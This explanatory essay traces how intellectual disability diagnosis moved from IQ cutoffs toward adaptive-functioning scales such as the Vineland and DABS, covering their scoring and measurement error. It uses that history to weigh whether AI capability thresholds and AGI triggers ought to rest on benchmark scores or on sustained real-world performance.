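# Adaptive functioning assessment as a model for AI capability thresholds

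## How clinicians came to measure everyday functioning, and why AI policy might

Adaptive functioning, also called adaptive behavior, is the set of conceptual, social and practical skills that a person actually uses in everyday life, such as handling money, following a conversation or getting dressed. Clinicians assess it together with intelligence when they diagnose intellectual disability, a condition that appears by around the start of adulthood. For much of the twentieth century, they based that diagnosis mainly on intelligence tests. From 1959 onward, American manuals formally included everyday functioning alongside the test score, and since 2013 the main psychiatric manual has graded the disability's severity by functioning instead of IQ.

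AI policy has a similar problem. Some contracts, company policies and laws set consequences for when an AI system becomes capable enough, and somebody has to decide what counts as evidence that it has. Test scores are quick to get, while results from real work take longer but may be closer to what the rule-writers care about. Clinicians have weighed the same two kinds of evidence about people for most of a century.

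### IQ, mental age and Doll's objection

The IQ scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 15. A score of 70 therefore lies two standard deviations below the average, and if scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people fall below it. An IQ cutoff is a fixed score, usually about 70, below which a person counts as having significantly low intellectual functioning. Small shifts in the cutoff matter a good deal. Figures from the National Academies put 2.68% of people at or below 70 and 5.48% at or below 75, so five points double the group. (The first figure is a little above 2.3% because it includes people who score exactly 70.)

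People paid attention to everyday functioning before there were tests for it. The National Research Council's *The Role of Adaptive Behavior Assessment* (2002), part of a study for the US disability benefits system, describes how people in the nineteenth century recognized what they called mental retardation by looking at whether someone depended on others, could take part in economic and social life, and could stay safe and healthy. ("Mental retardation" was the official American term until recently. Many people find it offensive, and "intellectual disability" has replaced it.) Doctors had no standard way to assess these things, so they relied on impressions of a patient's coordination, number of years behind in school, and even facial features.

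Intelligence tests at first gave clinicians a mental age, the age at which an average child does as well on the test as the person in question. An adult who scored the same as an average ten-year-old had a mental age of ten, regardless of what work that adult did. The State of Minnesota's *1950s and 1960s*, a history of disability policy, records a 1910 scheme that sorted people by mental age into "idiots", "imbeciles" and "morons", which were technical terms at the time.

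The psychologist Edgar Doll objected to defining the condition this way, partly because mental age put a significant share of the population into the category. He considered the main sign to be social inadequacy that stemmed from low intelligence. In 1936 he introduced the Vineland Social Maturity Scale, which had 117 items on how people performed everyday activities. It remained the main instrument of its kind for several decades. The National Research Council notes that Doll developed the scale for children and young people, so it did not cover adults and had few items on living in the community.

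Doll's 1941 definition kept low intelligence as the cause of everyday incompetence. J. D. Smith, in *Social Constructions of Mental Retardation*, a critical history of the definitions, quotes its six elements, which begin with "social incompetence" and continue "due to mental subnormality". Later definitions dropped two of the six, that the condition is constitutional in origin and that it is essentially incurable. The causal link between intelligence and everyday incompetence proved harder to settle.

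### Two criteria, one of them with a number

In 1959 the American Association on Mental Deficiency (renamed the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, or AAIDD, in 2007) added adaptive behavior to its definition. The definition now required both low general intelligence, beginning in the developmental period, and impairment in adaptive behavior. The 1961 revision set the intelligence cutoff at one standard deviation below the average, or any score under 85, but set no cutoff for adaptive behavior. Smith estimated that almost 16% of the population would have met the intelligence criterion, and a larger share of groups whose scores were lowered by poverty or an unfamiliar language.

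In principle, the adaptive criterion should have excluded most of those people from diagnosis. In 1972, critics including the psychologist Clausen argued that it had very little effect in practice and that diagnosis still rested on the intelligence test. The association responded in 1973 mainly by lowering the cutoff score from 85 to 70, which cut the eligible share of the population from about 16% to about 2.25%. Nearly one American in seven stopped meeting the intelligence criterion without any change in what they could do. A drawback was that fewer students were now eligible for special education. A 1977 manual relaxed the cutoff by letting clinicians diagnose people who scored up to ten points above 70 if they also had marked deficits in adaptive behavior.

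A more radical revision followed in 1992. The association, by then the American Association on Mental Retardation, required limitations in at least two of ten named skill areas, including self-care, social skills and work. It replaced the old grades of mild, moderate, severe and profound with four levels of support, meaning the help a person needs from others to function: intermittent, limited, extensive and pervasive. A former president of the association's own psychology division called the manual "a political manifesto, not a clinical document", and the psychologist Stephen Greenspan, who had some sympathy for the new approach, pointed out that it had no research base. The National Research Council also objected that abolishing the grades ignored substantial evidence that people with mild disability differ from people with more severe disability.

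Psychiatrists moved more slowly. The fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, DSM-IV (1994), required both low intelligence and limited adaptive functioning but kept four severity levels based on IQ alone. It gave no cutoff for adaptive functioning because of doubts about whether the existing scales covered every area of life, measured each one reliably or allowed for cultural differences. Those doubts were reasonable, since the companion chapter on intelligence testing, the National Research Council's *The Role of Intellectual Assessment* (2002), reports that adaptive behavior has proved at least as difficult to assess as intelligence.

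### What DSM-5 and the AAIDD's 12th edition changed

In 2013, DSM-5 changed how clinicians grade the severity of intellectual disability. They now rate it as mild, moderate, severe or profound based on the person's adaptive functioning. The clinical textbook chapter *Intellectual Disability* adds that the IQ criterion changed from a cutoff of 70 to an approximate range, such as 65 to 75. The adaptive criterion also changed, from impairment in two or more skill areas to impairment in at least one of three broad domains: conceptual, social and practical.

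*The 12th Edition of the AAIDD Diagnostic and Terminology Manual* (Schalock, Luckasson and Tasse, 2021) defines intellectual disability by significant limitations in both intellectual functioning and adaptive behavior, with onset before age 22. It tells clinicians to give intellectual functioning and adaptive behavior equal weight. The AAIDD's *FAQs on Intellectual Disability* sets the threshold for each at approximately two standard deviations below the mean, on a full IQ test and on at least one domain of a standardized adaptive scale. Clinicians must then use their judgment to interpret the scores in light of possible testing error. Under the manual, they may also sort people into subgroups after diagnosis, preferably by intensity of support needs.

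| Manual | Intelligence | Everyday functioning | Basis for grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association manual, 1961 | Below 85 | Impairment, no number | IQ bands |
| Association manual, 1992 | About 70 to 75 or below | Limits in 2 or more of 10 skill areas | Support needed |
| DSM-IV, 1994 | About 70 to 75 or below | Limits in 2 or more skill areas, no number | IQ bands |
| DSM-5, 2013 | About 65 to 75 or below | Impairment in 1 or more of 3 domains | Adaptive functioning |
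| AAIDD 12th edition, 2021 | About 2 standard deviations below the mean | About 2 standard deviations below the mean in 1 or more of 3 domains | Optional, preferably support needed |

Every manual in the table keeps low intelligence as a requirement for diagnosing intellectual disability. A person with an IQ of 110 who cannot manage daily life does not qualify under any of them, however severe the difficulty. Clinicians added poor everyday functioning as a second requirement, and DSM-5 then made functioning the sole basis for rating how severe the disability is. Because clinicians did not replace tests with observed performance, this history is not a precedent for doing so.

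### Why a score was not enough

The best-known complaint about classifying people by IQ alone is the phrase "the six-hour retarded child", from a 1970 report by the President's Committee on Mental Retardation on a conference about inner-city schools. One of the 92 participants described a child who was "retarded from 9 to 3, five days a week", based on an IQ score, but who coped well outside school. According to the report, participants agreed that many children with the label were like this. The report also includes figures from Wilson Riles, a California education official, showing that schools there placed children with Spanish surnames in special education at about three times the rate for white children, and Black children at close to four times the rate.

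This evidence is only suggestive. The consensus was the participants' opinion, nobody had measured how the children functioned at home, and the placement rates could have several explanations. Better data came from Jane Mercer's eight-year study of one American city, which screened a representative sample of 7,000 people. According to the University of California Press summary, schools gave the label to more people than any other agency did, relied on IQ for diagnosis, and labeled many people who scored above 70 and had no physical disability. A 1982 National Academies volume on special education reports that about two-thirds of people with a mild diagnosis may lose the label once they leave school and "disappear into the normal population".

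That last finding has at least three possible explanations. These people may have functioned adequately all along and been misjudged because of their scores. Adult life may have been less demanding than school in the areas where they were weak. Or they may have kept struggling after people stopped testing them. Only the first would clearly mean the test was wrong, and the loss of the label is not enough to establish which explanation is correct.

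IQ tests did predict how well children would do at school, which is what schools used them for. In *Testing in Educational Placement*, a survey of the evidence in the same 1982 volume, Travers reports that elementary pupils' IQ scores had correlations of 0.7 or higher with their later results on achievement tests, and of around 0.5 with their grades. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.) A six-hour child really was doing badly at school, but it was a mistake to treat a prediction about schoolwork as a judgment of the whole person. Travers also warns that prediction alone does not show that any test measures what it is supposed to measure. Parental income, for example, also predicts success at school, but it is not a measure of the child's intelligence.

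Even when two measures correlate strongly, they can often disagree about who falls below a cutoff. If two bell-shaped measures correlate at 0.7, only about a third of the people who score more than two standard deviations below the average on the first will score that low on the second. At a correlation of 0.5, fewer than one in five will. The bell curve is a simplification, and the calculation doesn't show which measure is right about a given person. But a strong correlation is a poor reason to substitute one measure for the other at an extreme threshold.

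People with high IQs can also have poor adaptive functioning. *Adaptive Behavior as an Alternative Outcome to Intelligence Quotient*, a 2021 study of preschool children in Flint, Michigan, cites several studies in which autistic people with high IQs had significantly impaired adaptive behavior. It attributes this to the difference between being able to acquire a skill and being likely to use it in daily life. The National Research Council makes the same distinction between "can do" and "does do". IQ tests are meant to measure what psychologists call maximal performance, the best a person can do when tested under good conditions, while adaptive scales are meant to measure typical performance, what the person usually does, unprompted, in ordinary conditions.

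The diagnosis is also meant, in large part, to work out what help someone needs. *Examining the Relationship between Adaptive Behavior and Intelligence* (2023) observes that IQ neither accurately reflects how well a person meets everyday demands nor predicts, by itself, the supports that person may need. IQ may still predict something about support, and the critics of the 1992 manual thought it did. But a clinician has more direct ways to find out how much help someone needs in the kitchen than asking them to define "parterre", a vocabulary item on one of the leading tests in Travers's day.

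### A test of the new criteria on 884 children

When DSM-5 appeared, many specialists expected its emphasis on functioning to lead to more diagnoses of intellectual disability. In The Transmitter's *Intellectual disability's DSM-5 debut* (May 2013), the neurologist Walter Kaufmann suggested that an autistic person with an IQ of 80 to 85 might now also be diagnosed with intellectual disability, which DSM-IV would have ruled out.

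In *To ID or not to ID?*, Papazoglou and colleagues (2014) applied the DSM-IV-TR and DSM-5 criteria for intellectual disability to the same 884 children, aged 6 to 16, who had been referred to clinics. They measured adaptive skills with a popular inventory. Under DSM-IV-TR, the revised text of the fourth edition, 166 children met the criteria, compared with 151 under DSM-5. This 9% drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

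A rule that requires one impaired domain may be stricter than one that requires two impaired skill areas, because each domain covers three or more skills. A child with two isolated weaknesses in different domains could meet the old criterion but miss the new one if stronger skills raised both domain scores above the cutoff for impairment. Kaufmann made the point about the size of the domains some five years after DSM-5 came out, in The Transmitter's *Intellectual disability's introduction in the DSM-5*, but also wrote that it was not clear why diagnoses had declined. The study reporting the decline was then still the only empirical study of the question, and it covered children who had already been referred.

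The study shows that experts who knew the field well read a new functional criterion and guessed the direction of its effect wrongly, which is rather sobering for anyone drafting a threshold. It does not show which rule is more accurate, because it had no independent record of which children were really disabled. It also isn't evidence that IQ misleads, since both rules use IQ.

### Must low intelligence be the cause?

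Doll's "due to" has partly survived in later definitions. According to the National Research Council, ICD-10, the World Health Organization's tenth classification of diseases, treated adaptive deficits as resulting from intellectual ones. DSM-IV described intellectual limitation as "accompanied by" adaptive limitation, which makes functioning sound like a supplement to the main criterion. A rival definition from a division of the American Psychological Association used "concurrently", which means the two limitations exist side by side and could be listed in either order.

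DSM-5 reintroduced the idea that intellectual deficits cause adaptive ones, in a statement linking the two. Tassé and colleagues, arguing the AAIDD's side, called the statement erroneous and asked for its immediate removal. They argue that intelligence and adaptive behavior correlate strongly but that a causal relation between them is unsupported, so clinicians should weigh the two jointly and equally.

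A causal requirement could keep the diagnosis from including people who function badly for reasons unrelated to intellect, such as depression, isolation or lack of schooling, but nobody has a way to establish the cause in an individual. If someone with a low IQ, autism and a chaotic childhood can't manage money, any of the three could be the reason, and an evaluator who must prove that it is the low IQ can nearly always point to the other two. That can decide the outcome of disability benefit claims and death penalty cases. Clinicians can apply the AAIDD's reading in practice, and it loses little because the low-IQ criterion already excludes most people who function badly for unrelated reasons.

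Anyone who judges an AI system by its results faces the same question. If a system fails at a month of office work because no one gave it access to the right files, does that count as a lack of capability? A performance-based rule has to specify how to treat such cases or leave the decision to the assessor.

### Terms from AI policy

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. Like an IQ test, it gives every test-taker the same problems under controlled conditions. But a benchmark score is usually just the share of tasks solved. Unlike an IQ score, it doesn't show where the test-taker falls within a population, so it has no natural counterpart to "two standard deviations below the mean".

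Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Some definitions rely on test results and others on economically useful work, so a system could meet one long before another.

An AGI trigger is a clause or rule under which rights, payments or duties change once AGI is declared or verified. For instance, a commercial agreement might end one partner's access to the other's technology at that point. Every such clause needs a condition and a person or body with the authority to declare it met.

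A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards. A system can reach some thresholds through a single dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, even if it is not AGI and is mediocre at everything else.

The proposed alternative to test scores is sustained real-world performance, meaning results on actual work over weeks or months, with a record of any human help. This help corresponds to what clinicians call support. If an engineer corrects a system every hour during a project, finishing the project doesn't show that the system could have done it alone.

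### The argument

Put as an argument for changing AI triggers and thresholds, the clinical comparison has four premises:

1. In people, test scores diverge from everyday functioning far enough to misclassify some of them.
2. The same holds for AI systems: benchmark scores diverge from performance in real use.
3. The purposes of AI triggers depend on real-world performance.
4. A trustworthy party can observe that performance in time for the trigger to do its job.

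Therefore AI triggers should measure sustained real-world performance.

The clinical evidence gives the first premise decent support, more from the studies of autistic people and Mercer's study of a city than from the work on the six-hour child. The premise holds only for some purposes, since IQ predicted schoolwork well enough.

The second premise does not follow from the first. Psychologists can infer a general ability from an IQ test because, as Travers summarizes, people who do well on one kind of item tend to do well on the others, so a significant part of the variation is common to all of them. Whether AI systems' abilities are correlated in the same way is a separate empirical question. If their abilities are more uneven than ours, a test score supports even weaker conclusions about an AI system than about a person, and the premise is stronger for AI than for people. Establishing that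 would require evidence about AI, not more evidence about children.

The third depends largely on the trigger. A payment clause meant to track economic value plausibly depends on what a system does in ordinary use. For a safeguard against catastrophic misuse, maximal performance is the right thing to measure, because a single success by a skilled user could cause all of the harm. Clinical practice has no real equivalent, since nobody diagnoses intellectual disability to guard against what a person can do at their best.

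The two cases seem to differ most on the fourth premise. When a clinician assesses someone's everyday functioning, parents and teachers have already observed that person for years. A new AI system has no such history, and a rule that must take effect before release cannot depend on months of results gathered afterward. Clinicians also rely on informants, people who know the person well and report what he or she does. These informants may have a stake in the answer, which the National Research Council lists among the standing concerns about adaptive scales. In AI, the company that stands to gain or lose from the finding will often have the fullest record of the system's work.

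Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion leaves open whether performance should supplement test scores or replace them. Taken literally, the clinical model supports using both. It requires a person to meet both criteria, so adding the second made the diagnosis harder to reach. An AI trigger built the same way would require both a high score and strong performance, so it would never fire earlier than a trigger that used the same score alone.

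## What adaptive functioning scales measure and how they are scored

An adaptive functioning scale is a list of everyday behaviors, sometimes several hundred. Someone who knows the person being assessed reports how often they do each one without help, and the clinician compares the total with those of other people the same age. Much of the work in designing a scale is writing rules for what counts as doing each behavior.

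### Why a skill counts only when someone uses it

Adaptive scales measure typical performance, whereas IQ tests measure maximal performance. For example, making dinner on an ordinary evening requires knowing how to cook, but also noticing that it is time to start, being willing to do it, and finishing without anyone stepping in. Tassé's 2017 handbook chapter *Adaptive Behavior* traces the interest in typical performance to Doll, who wrote in 1953 that his task was to measure "habitual performance" and not latent ability.

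One popular scale, for example, includes an item on whether the person folds clean clothes. Someone who knows how but never does it gets no credit. Tassé explains that such a rating reflects whether the person has learned the skill, recognizes when to use it, is willing to use it, and can do so without prompting. A low rating doesn't show which of these is missing. That is acceptable for a diagnosis, but a clinician planning help has to ask more questions, because a person who never learned to fold clothes needs different help from one who knows how but is unwilling.

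Specialists disagree about how to score someone who can do a task but refuses. The National Research Council cites the view that such refusal is a behavior problem and should not count as an adaptive deficit. Tassé would withhold full credit whatever the reason. His rule is easier to apply, since an informant can see that the laundry hasn't been done but can only guess why. But under his rule, a teenager who is able to do the tasks and refuses may get the same score as one who can't do them.

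### The three domains

The skills in the Diagnostic Adaptive Behavior Scale, listed in *Examining the Relationship between Adaptive Behavior and Intelligence*, illustrate what each domain covers. Conceptual skills include reading, writing, directing one's own activities, and understanding numbers, time and money. Social skills include getting along with other people, following rules, solving social problems and avoiding exploitation. Practical skills include washing and dressing, staying safe, getting around town, keeping to a schedule and doing a job.

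The boundaries between domains are a little arbitrary. For instance, understanding what money is worth is classed as a conceptual skill, while using it is classed as a practical one. Older scales also use different domains. The best known, the Vineland, has communication, socialization and daily living skills, which Tassé and colleagues have proposed treating as the conceptual, social and practical domains respectively.

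### The Vineland, step by step

The Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales descend from Doll's scale of 1936. The current edition, the Vineland-3 (2016), covers people from birth to age 90. Its publisher, Pearson, is piloting a successor, and the *Vineland-4 Pilot Manual* (2026) sets out the interviewing and rating rules in detail. The pilot doesn't produce scores that examiners can share with families, so the scoring steps below are those of the Vineland-3.

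The examiner first chooses an informant. Pearson requires someone who currently has frequent and extended contact with the person, usually because they live together. This tends to be a parent for a child, and a spouse or roommate for an adult. In the pilot, people aged 16 and over can also report on themselves, which the Vineland-3 interview does not allow.

The examiner then interviews the informant, starting with broad questions and narrowing down to how often the person does something and with how much help. The informant doesn't see the items during the interview. There is also a questionnaire version, in which the informant reads the items, and a parent completing both must do the interview first. The pilot has 627 items, but each interview covers only some of them. The examiner starts at a point that suits the person's age, works backward if necessary to find six consecutive items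 that the person usually does, then works forward to find six consecutive items that the person never does. Scoring assumes that the person can do everything easier than the first six and nothing harder than the last six.

Each behavior gets 2 points for "usually", 1 for "sometimes" and 0 for "never". These words have special meanings:

- "Usually" means usually when the situation calls for it. A person who makes a medical appointment once a year, unprompted, can get full marks for it.
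- The person has to do the whole thing. Someone who washes their own hair but always needs help rinsing it gets 0 for an item that covers both.
- Reminders count as help. If a person hangs up a wet towel only when told to, the rating is "never".
- Equipment does not count as help, provided the person manages it alone. Someone who gets around town in a wheelchair without assistance gets full credit for getting around town.

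A behavior is scored 0 if the person never does it, even when the reason is that other people don't allow it. A teenager whose parents won't let her go out without a chaperone gets 0 for going out without one. By the same rule, an AI system would get 0 for office work if it had no access to the files it needed. The rule makes sense for describing how someone lives now, but less so for predicting what they would do once the restriction was gone, which is often what people want to know about an AI system.

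Some kinds of support are also hard to classify as equipment or help. Pearson's rules count a person as independent if they manage the day with their own checklist, but not if a caregiver draws up the schedule and prompts each step. Software that an engineer has built around an AI system could count as either equipment or help. A general-purpose tool that the system operates by itself resembles a wheelchair, while instructions that someone rewrites for every new task are more like the caregiver's schedule.

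The pilot also adds items about work, on topics such as reliability, safety and cooperation with colleagues. An examiner may use them only if the person has had a job or regular volunteer position for at least ten hours a week over at least three months. The developers evidently thought that a few days of observation would not be enough for these items.

### From raw points to a standard score

The points for each group of items add up to a raw score, which means little until the examiner compares it with those of a norm sample, a large group the publisher chose to represent the general population. Suppose ten-year-olds in the norm sample average 60 points on one group of items, with a standard deviation of 8. A ten-year-old with 44 points is then two standard deviations below average. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that becomes 100 − 2 × 15 = 70. A seven-year-old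 with the same 44 points might be average for that age and score 100.

The Vineland-3 is scored in stages, using printed or computerized tables instead of a formula. Each subdomain, such as personal care, first gets a score on a scale with an average of 15 and a standard deviation of 3. The subdomain scores are combined into a standard score for each domain, and the domain scores are combined into an overall score, the Adaptive Behavior Composite.

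Because the comparison group gets older along with the child, a child who learns new skills more slowly than other children will have a rising raw score but a falling standard score. The falling score can mislead parents into thinking the child has lost skills.

According to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's patient guide, *Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales*, the composite runs from 20 to 160 and most people score between 85 and 115. A score below 85 may indicate difficulty with some everyday skills, and one below 70 suggests more significant problems. A person who scores 65 on socialization and 95 on the other two domains will have a composite well above 70, but a single low domain is enough to meet the adaptive criterion in DSM-5 or the AAIDD manual. Clinicians making the diagnosis therefore need to look at the domain scores.

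### A scale for the cutoff and a scale for support

The Vineland must cover everyone from newborns to the very old, so it has few items suited to any particular person. The National Research Council notes that a subscale of this kind may contain only one or two behaviors typical of a ten-year-old. Scales can also have too few hard items. In unpublished data on about 27,000 people with mild intellectual disability, at least three-quarters got perfect scores on three of the five parts of one scale, so those parts could not distinguish them from people with no disability.

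Tassé and colleagues built the Diagnostic Adaptive Behavior Scale (DABS) solely to decide whether someone falls below the cutoff. It has 75 items, 25 in each domain, covers ages 4 to 21 and takes about half an hour. Tassé, its senior author, describes the aim as the greatest precision at two standard deviations below the average.

The method behind the DABS, item response theory, estimates how likely people at each level of ability are to pass each item. In the simplest models, the information an item provides about a person is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is that person's chance of passing, so it is greatest at p = 0.5. An item that someone has a 95% chance of passing provides less than a fifth as much information about that person as one they have a 50% chance of passing. The standard error of the final score is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a developer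 who wants a small error near a score of 70 picks items that people near 70 pass about half the time. This makes scores less precise for everyone else, and the DABS is not meant for planning a person's training or support. The psychologist Scott Spreat, who later co-wrote the DABS, concluded in 1999 that it was unrealistic to expect a single test to serve all these purposes. A threshold for AI systems has a similarly narrow purpose, and a general-purpose benchmark may have very few tasks near the level that matters.

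For the AAIDD's Supports Intensity Scale, an interviewer asks what help a person would need to do activities such as preparing meals or visiting friends successfully, even if they don't do them at present. Each activity gets three ratings from 0 to 4, for how often the person would need help, how much time the help would take on a day when they needed it, and what type of help they would need, which ranges from none, through monitoring and prompting, to full physical assistance. High scores mean greater need. The comparison group is other people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, so an average score means average need within that group.

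On the Vineland, a woman who cooks well but always needs a reminder to start gets 0 for cooking, and so does a man who needs someone else to do all of it. The Supports Intensity Scale gives them very different ratings. This second kind of record is more useful to an employer deciding how many people must supervise an AI system, or to a rule-writer asking whether it can replace them, because it shows how much help the work took, not only that some was needed.

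### How much error a score contains

If the same person took a test many times without learning from it or changing in between, the scores would still vary. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between one of those scores and their average. It follows from two assumptions: that each observed score is a true score plus a random error, and that the errors are unrelated to the true scores. The variance of observed scores (the square of their standard deviation) is then the variance of true scores plus the variance of errors. Reliability is the share of the total that comes from true scores, so the share that comes from errors is 1 − reliability. Taking the square root gives

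standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability).

With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.96, the standard error of measurement is 15 × √0.04 = 15 × 0.2 = 3 points. According to Tassé, the recommended practice is to report a 95% range of two standard errors on either side of the score. Someone who scores 72 therefore has a range of about 66 to 78. This includes the usual cutoff of 70, so a clinician can't tell from that score alone whether the person is above or below the cutoff.

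A reliability of 0.96 is very good, and small declines from it matter more than one might expect.

| Reliability | Standard error | 95% range for a score of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 69 to 75 |
| 0.96 | 3.0 | 66 to 78 |
| 0.90 | 4.7 | 63 to 81 |
| 0.85 | 5.8 | 61 to 83 |
| 0.80 | 6.7 | 59 to 85 |

For the third edition of the Adaptive Behavior Assessment System (ABAS-3), a leading alternative to the Vineland, Tassé reports reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.99 for the overall score but 0.85 to 0.99 for the three domain scores. Each domain has fewer items than the full scale, yet the diagnosis depends on the domain scores. Moving from one overall score to three domain scores lets clinicians see a weakness in a single area, but the score for that area can be much less reliable.

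These figures describe internal consistency, which is how well the items on a scale agree with one another when one informant answers all of them. They do not account for differences between informants. The National Research Council found that agreement between informants and between occasions was mostly 0.90 or above and seldom below 0.80. At 0.80, the 95% band is more than twice as wide as in the worked example. The formula also does not cover errors that push every score in the same direction, such as those from an informant who always exaggerates.

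### How closely the scores follow IQ

The most thorough estimate of the correlation between IQ and adaptive behavior comes from a meta-analysis in Alexander's 2017 dissertation, *The Relation between Intelligence and Adaptive Behavior*, which led to a journal article with Matthew Reynolds. The dissertation pooled 148 samples with 16,468 people in total and found an average correlation of 0.46. Correcting for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow or wide range of IQs raised the correlation to 0.51, which means that differences in IQ account for about 26% (0.51 squared) of the variation in adaptive scores.

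The correlation between IQ and adaptive functioning varies widely around this average. In samples with an average IQ in the 40s, the corrected correlation was 0.75. It was 0.51 for the 60s, 0.47 for the 70s and 0.35 for scores from 100 to 109. IQ therefore predicts functioning best among people whose diagnosis is rarely in doubt, and considerably less well near the cutoff. It may predict even less well within a narrow band of scores. *Associations between executive functions, intelligence and adaptive behaviour in children and adolescents*, a small study of young people with mild intellectual disability, found a correlation of 0.21 between IQ and the Vineland composite, which was not statistically significant. Ratings of the young people's problems with planning and self-control correlated more strongly with the composite, at −0.44. Some of this difference may be because the ratings and the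 Vineland both rely on reports of daily behavior.

How strongly IQ correlates with adaptive functioning also depends on the kind of skill. *Examining the Relationship between Adaptive Behavior and Intelligence* reports that, in a clinic sample of 57 young people, IQ correlated at 0.64 with conceptual skills, which are the most like schoolwork, and at 0.39 with practical skills. The correlation with social skills was 0.28, too weak to be statistically significant in a sample of that size.

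Alexander also compared ways of collecting the information. The corrected correlation with IQ was 0.49 when parents or other caregivers reported on a person's behavior, 0.42 when teachers did, and 0.60 when examiners had people carry out everyday tasks in front of them. The last figure is plausibly higher because a staged task brings out a person's best effort, which makes it more like the IQ test the scale was supposed to complement. Only five samples used direct assessment, so the difference might not hold up. If it does, realistic-looking exercises may be a poor substitute for observing an AI system at work.

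### Autistic people with average or high IQ

The gap between IQ and everyday functioning is clearest in autism. *The misnomer of 'high functioning autism'* (2019) used a register of diagnoses in Western Australia to compare 1,041 autistic children who had an intellectual disability with 1,184 who did not. IQ was a weak predictor of their Vineland scores. Singh Chawla (2019) reports in *Large study supports discarding the term 'high-functioning autism'* that Vineland scores were on average 28 points below IQ in the children without intellectual disability and 4.5 points below in the children with one. In a conference abstract on nearly the same sample, Alvares, Bebbington and colleagues (2019) add that the correlation between IQ and socialization was not statistically significant among the children without intellectual disability.

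A European study of 417 autistic people aged 6 to 31 found much the same thing. *Investigating the factors underlying adaptive functioning in autism* (Tillmann, San José Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) reports an average IQ of 96.6, close to that of the general population, but an average Vineland composite of 70.3. Of the 369 people with both scores, 263 (71%) had an IQ at least 15 points above their composite. In the general population, roughly one person in six would have a gap that large if the two scores correlate at 0.51 and follow bell curves, because their difference would have a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 − 2 × 0.51), or about 15 points.

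These numbers call for caution for two reasons. Sorting children by IQ will produce a bigger gap in the high-IQ group whenever the two measures correlate imperfectly, so some of the contrast between 28 points and 4.5 comes from the sorting itself. Autism is also defined partly by difficulty with social communication, so low socialization scores partly follow from the diagnosis. Neither reason explains the whole gap. Sorting by IQ can't account for the low average across the entire European sample. That sample also scored nearly as low on daily living skills (72.4) as on socialization (70.1), even though cooking and getting dressed aren't part of the diagnosis.

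Andrew Whitehouse, who led the Australian study, told Singh Chawla that policymakers had used the label "high functioning" to decide who received services or funding without carefully evaluating each person's needs. A child with an IQ of 100 could lose help with tasks that the IQ test didn't cover.

### Informants who guess, disagree or have an interest

Adaptive scores depend almost entirely on another person's memory and judgment. Tassé argues that the method is objective because informants answer standard questions about behavior they have directly observed. He adds that clinicians should regard the information as less reliable if an informant guesses on more than two items in a domain. But guessing may be hard to avoid. When an informant hasn't seen the behavior, Pearson tells examiners to ask for a guess, mark the item as a guess, and give credit only on strong evidence. This comes up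 most with independent adults, whose partners and roommates rarely see them at work.

Informants also disagree. A mother and a teacher may give different accounts of the same boy and both be right, if he behaves differently at home and in class. For this reason, the manuals for the major scales encourage clinicians to consult more than one person. But a single informant normally completes each form, and the clinician has to use judgment to reconcile the results.

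A more serious worry is that some informants want a particular answer. Parents may lose disability benefits if their child scores too well. The National Research Council says developers have responded with clearer scoring instructions, training for examiners, and checks on whether informants agree with each other and with their own earlier answers. These measures work much better against carelessness than against bias, because two parents who both want the benefit can agree perfectly and give the same slanted answers a month later. Better reassurance comes from a federal review of the benefits program, which found such deception to be uncommon, although it covered American parents and not AI companies.

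Self-reports are biased in a different way. According to Tassé's summary of the AAIDD's guidance, people with intellectual disability tend to present themselves as more capable than they are and to say yes to people in authority. Self-reports can therefore hide the deficits the clinician is looking for, and the guidance allows them only with caution and alongside reports from other informants.

### Culture and setting

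Adaptive scales measure how well people meet the expectations of their society, so their norms are tied to a time and place. Critics have argued that the age norms reflect how white, middle-class Americans bring up children and make children from other backgrounds look less capable. A child whose family doesn't expect her to dress herself at four may not do so, and she will lose points. In its rules for the pilot, Pearson describes clearing one's dishes after a meal as something people never outgrow, at least in mainstream Western culture.

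In reply, the National Research Council cited research from the 1970s and 1980s in which U.S. majority and minority groups performed comparably on the scales, and noted that the norm samples include minorities. It found little evidence that race or ethnicity affects scores beyond the effects of income. It was less confident about language, because developers had rarely checked that translated items were as difficult as the originals. The evidence it cited is fairly strong for Americans who speak English but weaker for everyone else.

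Where a person lives can also raise or lower the score. In a prison or a well-run residential home, staff decide when people eat, wash and go to bed, so somebody who could not organize a day alone may appear to manage well. An institution can also keep people from using skills they have. Tassé cites a review of 23 studies that followed people with developmental disabilities as they moved into less restrictive homes in the community. Adaptive behavior improved in all but three. The residents may have learned new skills or finally had a chance to use old ones, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

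Clinicians usually address this by gathering evidence from several settings, including school and employment records, and judging the person against life in the community. When the present setting is too unusual, they may ask informants to describe an earlier period, sometimes 15 or 20 years ago. Critics object that the scales were not standardized for such distant memories. Tassé accepts the practice if clinicians take precautions, mainly because there may be no other way to learn how the person functioned then.

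### What the scales leave out

Stephen Greenspan has long argued that the most important thing about many people with mild intellectual disability is how easily others can deceive them, and that adaptive scales miss this. Someone may cook, take the bus and hold down a job, then hand over their savings to a new friend. Greenspan considers such exploitation central to why these people need protection, yet the scales of the time had no items on gullibility. He also explained why the developers' statistics had not revealed the omission. The developers relied on factor analysis, which groups items by how strongly they correlate. It can show that two groups of items measure much the same thing, but it can't reveal a skill that no item covers.

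The National Research Council saw merit in the idea in 2002 but noted that there was still no research on credulity in people with intellectual disability. The DABS has since included items on gullibility and naivety, so Greenspan's criticism has had some effect. But gullibility is still hard to rate from everyday observation. An informant can report how someone handles breakfast because it happens every day, but can't observe how they would respond to a swindler unless they have met one. A good rating may just mean that nobody has tried to deceive the person.

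## IQ cutoffs and functional evidence in death penalty and disability benefit cases

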